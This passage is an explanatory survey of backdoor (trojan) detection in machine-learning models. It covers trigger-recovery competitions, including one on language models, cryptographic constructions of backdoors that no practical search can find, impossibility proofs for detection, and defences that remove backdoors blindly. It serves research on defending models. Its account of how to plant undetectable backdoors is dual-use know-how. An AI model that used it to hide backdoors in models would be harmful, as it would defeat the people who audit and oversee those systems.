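| **Planted trigger** | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| **ASR** | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |

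Four of the five entries found the chair trigger, even though it worked on less than a fifth of pictures. An investigator can recover a trigger even when the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) is low.

Some of SNAFUE's wrong answers were probably things that the classifier would have linked to the target class even without the backdoor. A barrel looks like a drum, for example, and boxing gloves often appear next to a punching bag. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 try to avoid this by penalising patterns that resemble the target class. Prototype Generation reports that maximising the class score alone tended to bring out the ordinary features of the class and hide the trigger.

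TextCAVs produces a list of words instead of a picture. It uses CLIP to convert each word into a direction in the classifier's features, then measures how quickly the target class's score rises in that direction. It does the same with a clean ImageNet classifier and ranks the words by the difference. Suppose the target class is "drum". Its score rises by 0.6 in the "carrot" direction in the suspicious model and by 0.05 in the clean one, while in the "drumstick" direction it rises by 0.7 in both. The differences are 0.55 and 0, so "carrot" ranks first. This works well if the trigger is something with a name and the investigator has a clean model to compare with.

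Entrants could also try to beat the earlier 49% on the 12 known triggers. Yun and co-workers did so with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of one of the generator tools. Across both tests, people could identify every patch and object trigger with at least some of the tools, but style triggers remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to show a style clearly, or that people may not recognise one. In the second case, the recovered style might still be good enough to repair the model.

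### A working trigger can be far from the planted one

A 2023 competition on language models scored separately how well a recovered trigger works and how closely it matches the planted one, which none of these image tests did. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers, each a short text that made a single model produce a particular output. Entrants received the outputs and had to find the triggers.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports one entrant's experiments, in which the best search found texts that produced the right output 98.7% of the time. These texts scored 0.167 for overlap with the planted triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random sentences of the same general kind scored 0.14, because they share a few words with the triggers by chance.

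*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), which analyses the same competition, questions whether anyone can recover such triggers from the outputs alone. The gap may be smaller for images, because a search for a text trigger has to choose among whole words and can't follow a gradient smoothly from one to the next. A search for an image patch can also get the position right even if the colours are wrong. The table shows what each of these tests measured.

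| Test | What entrants had to provide | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, detection rounds | Probability of a backdoor | Detection |
| TrojAI, removal rounds | Repaired model | Remaining ASR and accuracy |
| 2022 competition, first task | Target class | Identification of the target |
| 2022 competition, second task | Area of the patch | Fidelity of position and shape, ignoring the pattern |
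| ImageNet test with 12 triggers | Pictures or captions | Whether people could pick the planted trigger from eight options |
| ImageNet test with secret triggers | Name of an object | Identification of the planted trigger, but not its exact appearance |
| 2023 language model competition | Trigger texts | Working triggers and fidelity, scored separately |

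## Are there backdoors that no search can find?

An attacker who trains the model can plant a backdoor that no practical search will find, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The known proofs don't cover an attacker who only adds poisoned images to someone else's training set. The theoretical limits on detecting that kind of attack are weaker, and most depend on what the defender is willing to assume.

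### A backdoor behind a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved later by changing a few insignificant digits in it. The paper's first proof assumes that the company can add its own calculation to the model, that the bank can only query the model, and that secure digital signatures exist.

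A digital signature is a number that proves who wrote a message. The signer has a secret key for making signatures, and everyone else has a public key that can only check them. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the secret key is 7. To sign the message 5, the signer raises it to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 14. Anyone can check this by raising 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744 and leaves a remainder of 5, the original message. With numbers this small, a forger could try all 33 possibilities, but real keys have hundreds of digits. (Real schemes also scramble the message first, so that a forger can't pick a signature and work backwards to a message that fits.)

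In an image classifier, the attacker could store the signature in the last binary digit of a few thousand pixel values and treat the rest of the picture as the message. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the label the attacker wants. Otherwise, it classifies the picture as usual. Setting those digits changes each value by at most 1/255, which nobody would see.

An ordinary picture has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the backdoored model and the clean one agree on every picture the bank can produce. To find one on which they differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. This is still true if the bank has the weights, although it might then notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

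Trigger inversion would fail on such a model because it improves a pattern step by step, and an almost correct signature works no better than a random one. The search might still return a pattern that changes the label, but this would be an ordinary adversarial perturbation. A signature also fits only one message, so the attacker has to compute a new one for every picture, and someone else who had many triggered pictures still couldn't make another.

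Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add one layer to any network, keeping it about the same size, so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. But an owner who tried to retrain it could notice that nothing had changed, which would be suspicious.

### Hiding the backdoor in random weights

The second proof covers an observer who has all the weights and the training data. It assumes that the network has one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator, and that training adjusts only the output layer. It also assumes that the observer can't solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

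Each hidden neuron computes

cos(2π · (g · x + b))

where x is the picture, g is the neuron's list of random weights and b is a random constant. The attacker picks a secret pattern k and draws the weights so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus one half for every neuron. Suppose g · x + b is 0.1 for some picture, so the neuron outputs 0.81. If g · k is 3.5, adding k to the picture raises the sum to 3.6, and the output becomes −0.81. Every neuron changes sign in this way, so the final score does too, and a two-class model changes its answer.

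Under the lattice assumption, no efficient program can distinguish these weights from truly random ones. The attacker can use the correct training program and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. A client who checked every step of the training would still have to check where those numbers came from.

Unlike a signature, this trigger is the same for every picture, so someone with a triggered picture and its clean original can subtract the original to get k, and then activate the backdoor on any picture. The backdoor may also give the attacker less power than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret pattern can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the attacker's.

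Ordinary image classifiers don't meet the conditions of the proof. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the proof compares the suspicious weights with a known random distribution, and nobody knows what distribution a trained network's weights should follow. In a deep network, the hidden signal would also have to survive many layers. Another method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. It works for arbitrary networks in theory but is far too slow to use.

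SmoothInv failed on the edited models that Eggen and colleagues built, but the theory behind those models has the same gap. The researchers proved undetectability only in an idealised setting, not for real trained networks.

### A proof for deeper networks

The July 2026 proof by Bogdanov and colleagues covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must have frozen random weights and output far fewer values than it receives. The later layers can be trained, but they must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The input values must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as they are in an 8-bit image.

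Suppose a neuron in the first layer has the weights 0.7, 1.2, −0.4 and 0.9. Adding the pattern (1, −1, 1, 1) to its inputs changes the sum by 0.7 − 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.9, which is zero. With four weights, anyone can find this pattern by trying all 16 combinations of signs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so there are more than 10⁹⁰⁰ combinations, and the same pattern has to work for every neuron in the layer. The attacker avoids the search by choosing the pattern first and then drawing random weights that almost cancel out when combined with it.

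Honestly generated random weights almost always have such patterns too, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. An observer with unlimited time would find one in either kind of model, so finding one would not show that the model was backdoored. The two kinds are not identical, though, and the observer's best possible advantage over guessing scales roughly with the square root of the first layer's ratio of outputs to inputs. With 100 inputs per output, this advantage is on the order of 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

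This backdoor makes the model treat two different inputs as almost the same, which could hide a change that the model should detect. It doesn't make the model assign images to a target class. Most image classifiers also have a trained first layer, so they don't meet the first condition. But the theory is getting closer to models people use. Bogdanov and colleagues cite another 2026 result that covers pre-trained image classifiers under a different hardness assumption.

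### Triggers that could be ordinary features

An attacker who controls only training pictures can hide a trigger by making it look like something found in ordinary pictures. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) pasted computer-generated hats on ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat".

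Suppose instead that nobody tampered with the data, and a photographer liked putting hats on cats. The training set and the model could be the same as in the poisoned case. No method can distinguish the two cases, because its input would be the same files in both.

A defender therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack, as Neural Cleanse does by looking for a small trigger. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that no detector can work against every attacker without any information about the attack, unless the data can take only very few values. They add that detection can still work in specific situations.

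Khaddaj and colleagues chose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output for the correct training label on pictures with the feature, after training on k other pictures that have it. For a red square that the attacker labels "dog", g is low when k is 0 and high when k is the full number of poisoned pictures, so it must rise quickly somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

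To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 networks for each test, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used these networks to estimate how much each training picture affects the output on every other picture, then searched for groups of pictures that strongly support each other. In eight tests, the resulting scores separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC between 74.4% and 95.5%. They then removed the highest-scoring pictures, usually a tenth of the training set, and trained a new model.

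The table shows how often models classified triggered pictures correctly in four of the tests. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier method that assumes poisoned pictures don't help the model classify clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | 1.5% | 19.90% | 30.99% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
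| Changed labels | 5% | 10.67% | 13.33% | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.89% | 85.60% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| Clean-label, no adversarial perturbation | 10% | 52.08% | 71.93% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

The new method worked in every test, but the older one did slightly better in most of them and doesn't need 100,000 networks. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 pictures the new method removed were clean, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight tests.

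In one test, the assumption failed at first. Half the training set contained more than enough poisoned pictures to teach the classifier the trigger, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem, but the researchers had found the cause by looking at pictures they knew to be poisoned, which a defender can't do.

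The lack of a general guarantee matters little when the trigger is a white square on mislabelled pictures, because ordinary photographs rarely contain the same white square in the same corner. It matters more for triggers such as hats or glasses, because even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show whether anyone had planted the trigger.

### A game between attacker and defender

Sometimes a defender has one suspicious input and only needs to know whether it activates a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

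1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean model f.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces f with a model f*, which must give a different answer on x* but can differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the whole model and can draw additional random inputs. The trigger has to be random. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a model that already gave a strange answer on x* and "plant" the backdoor by correcting that answer, and the defender would see nothing odd about the corrected model.

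If computing time doesn't matter, the defender can train new models on random inputs labelled by the suspicious model, and let them vote on the suspicious input, x*. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 2,000 inputs then has less than a 20% chance of containing any input that the attacker changed. The vote also depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that this kind of model can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 20, a suitable learning method gets a random input wrong at most 20/2,000, or 1%, of the time. The new models will usually give the original answer on x*, and the suspicious model will disagree with them. If the VC dimension is 2,000, the limit on the error is 100%, which guarantees nothing. In general, the defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

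This defence can take far too long, because the learning method behind the guarantee needs exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever that kind of model can be learned efficiently. For general programs of moderate size, they proved that no efficient defence exists, assuming obfuscation and basic cryptography work. In their proof, the attacker changes the program's answer on a single input and then obfuscates the program. A defender with unlimited time could win, but one with realistic time limits does hardly better than guessing.

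Some models, such as decision trees, are easy to defend. A decision tree sends each input down a path of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label. If the tree has 1,000 paths and inputs are uniformly random, fewer than 0.1% of inputs will go through 20 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long path to single them out, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions.

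An ordinary poisoned image classifier doesn't fit the game well, because the attacker chooses the patch and a triggered picture isn't a random draw from the clean ones. Large networks can often fit tens of thousands of training pictures with arbitrary labels, so their VC dimension is huge and the guarantee would require a tiny ε. The impossibility result doesn't apply either, because it relies on an attacker who can write any program, while a data poisoner has to accept whatever network training produces.

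### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) discuss methods that remove a backdoor without checking whether there is one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs even if you can't see them.

The idea comes from older work on programs that make occasional mistakes. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5 without entering it directly, you pick a random number such as 62 and have the program compute 7 + 62, which is 69, and 5 − 62, which is −57 and wraps around to 43. Then you have it compute 69 + 43, which gives 12. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so if you repeat this with other random numbers, the most common result is very likely correct.

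The simplest version for a model assumes that the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, and the model is accurate on most of them. The defender picks two random points on a line through a suspicious input and extrapolates from the model's answers there to estimate the answer at the input. For example, if the answers are 5 and 6 at distances 2 and 3 on the same side of the input, the estimate is 3. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

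The attacker may have corrupted the suspicious input and everything near it, but the method mostly queries the classifier at points far away. Randomized smoothing queries it only at nearby points, so an attacker who corrupts the whole neighbourhood can defeat it. The 2022 paper proved that smoothing can remove backdoors whose triggers are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

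Extending the line also magnifies errors. The basic guarantee requires the model's typical error to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that factor is 61,440. A second version of the guarantee reduces this magnification if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

The larger obstacle for image classifiers is that whether a picture shows a cat is far from a linear function of its pixels, and photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees. They showed that if the true labels have no structure, cleaning a model through queries takes at least as much work as training a new one. Photographs do have structure, but nobody has described it precisely enough to prove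 that such cleaning would work.

### What an attacker can do with training data alone

None of these proofs shows that someone who only poisons training data can plant a cryptographically undetectable backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that this probably can't work, because spectral methods find poisoned data. That seems too optimistic as a general rule, since spectral signatures missed many poisoned pictures in the eyeglasses and hidden-trigger attacks. But the best TrojAI scanners recognised most backdoored models in several rounds, so backdoors learned from data often leave traces that a cryptographic backdoor would not.

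*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) studies this weaker attacker. It measures the vulnerability of a learning problem by its memorization capacity, which is roughly how much extra behaviour a model can learn without getting ordinary inputs wrong. In the two-pixel classifier from the start, pixel b is always dark in clean pictures, so the attacker can use its weight freely. A classifier that used only pixel a would have no such capacity. The paper proves that some natural learning problems can't be backdoored, but an image classifier with millions of weights presumably has plenty of capacity.

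The paper also proves that, under similar assumptions, finding the poisoned examples in a training set is nearly equivalent to learning an accurate model that resists the backdoor. Someone who has to train on poisoned data therefore can't expect avoiding the backdoor to be much easier than finding the poisoned examples, even though the 2024 methods can sometimes remove a backdoor from a trained model without looking for them.
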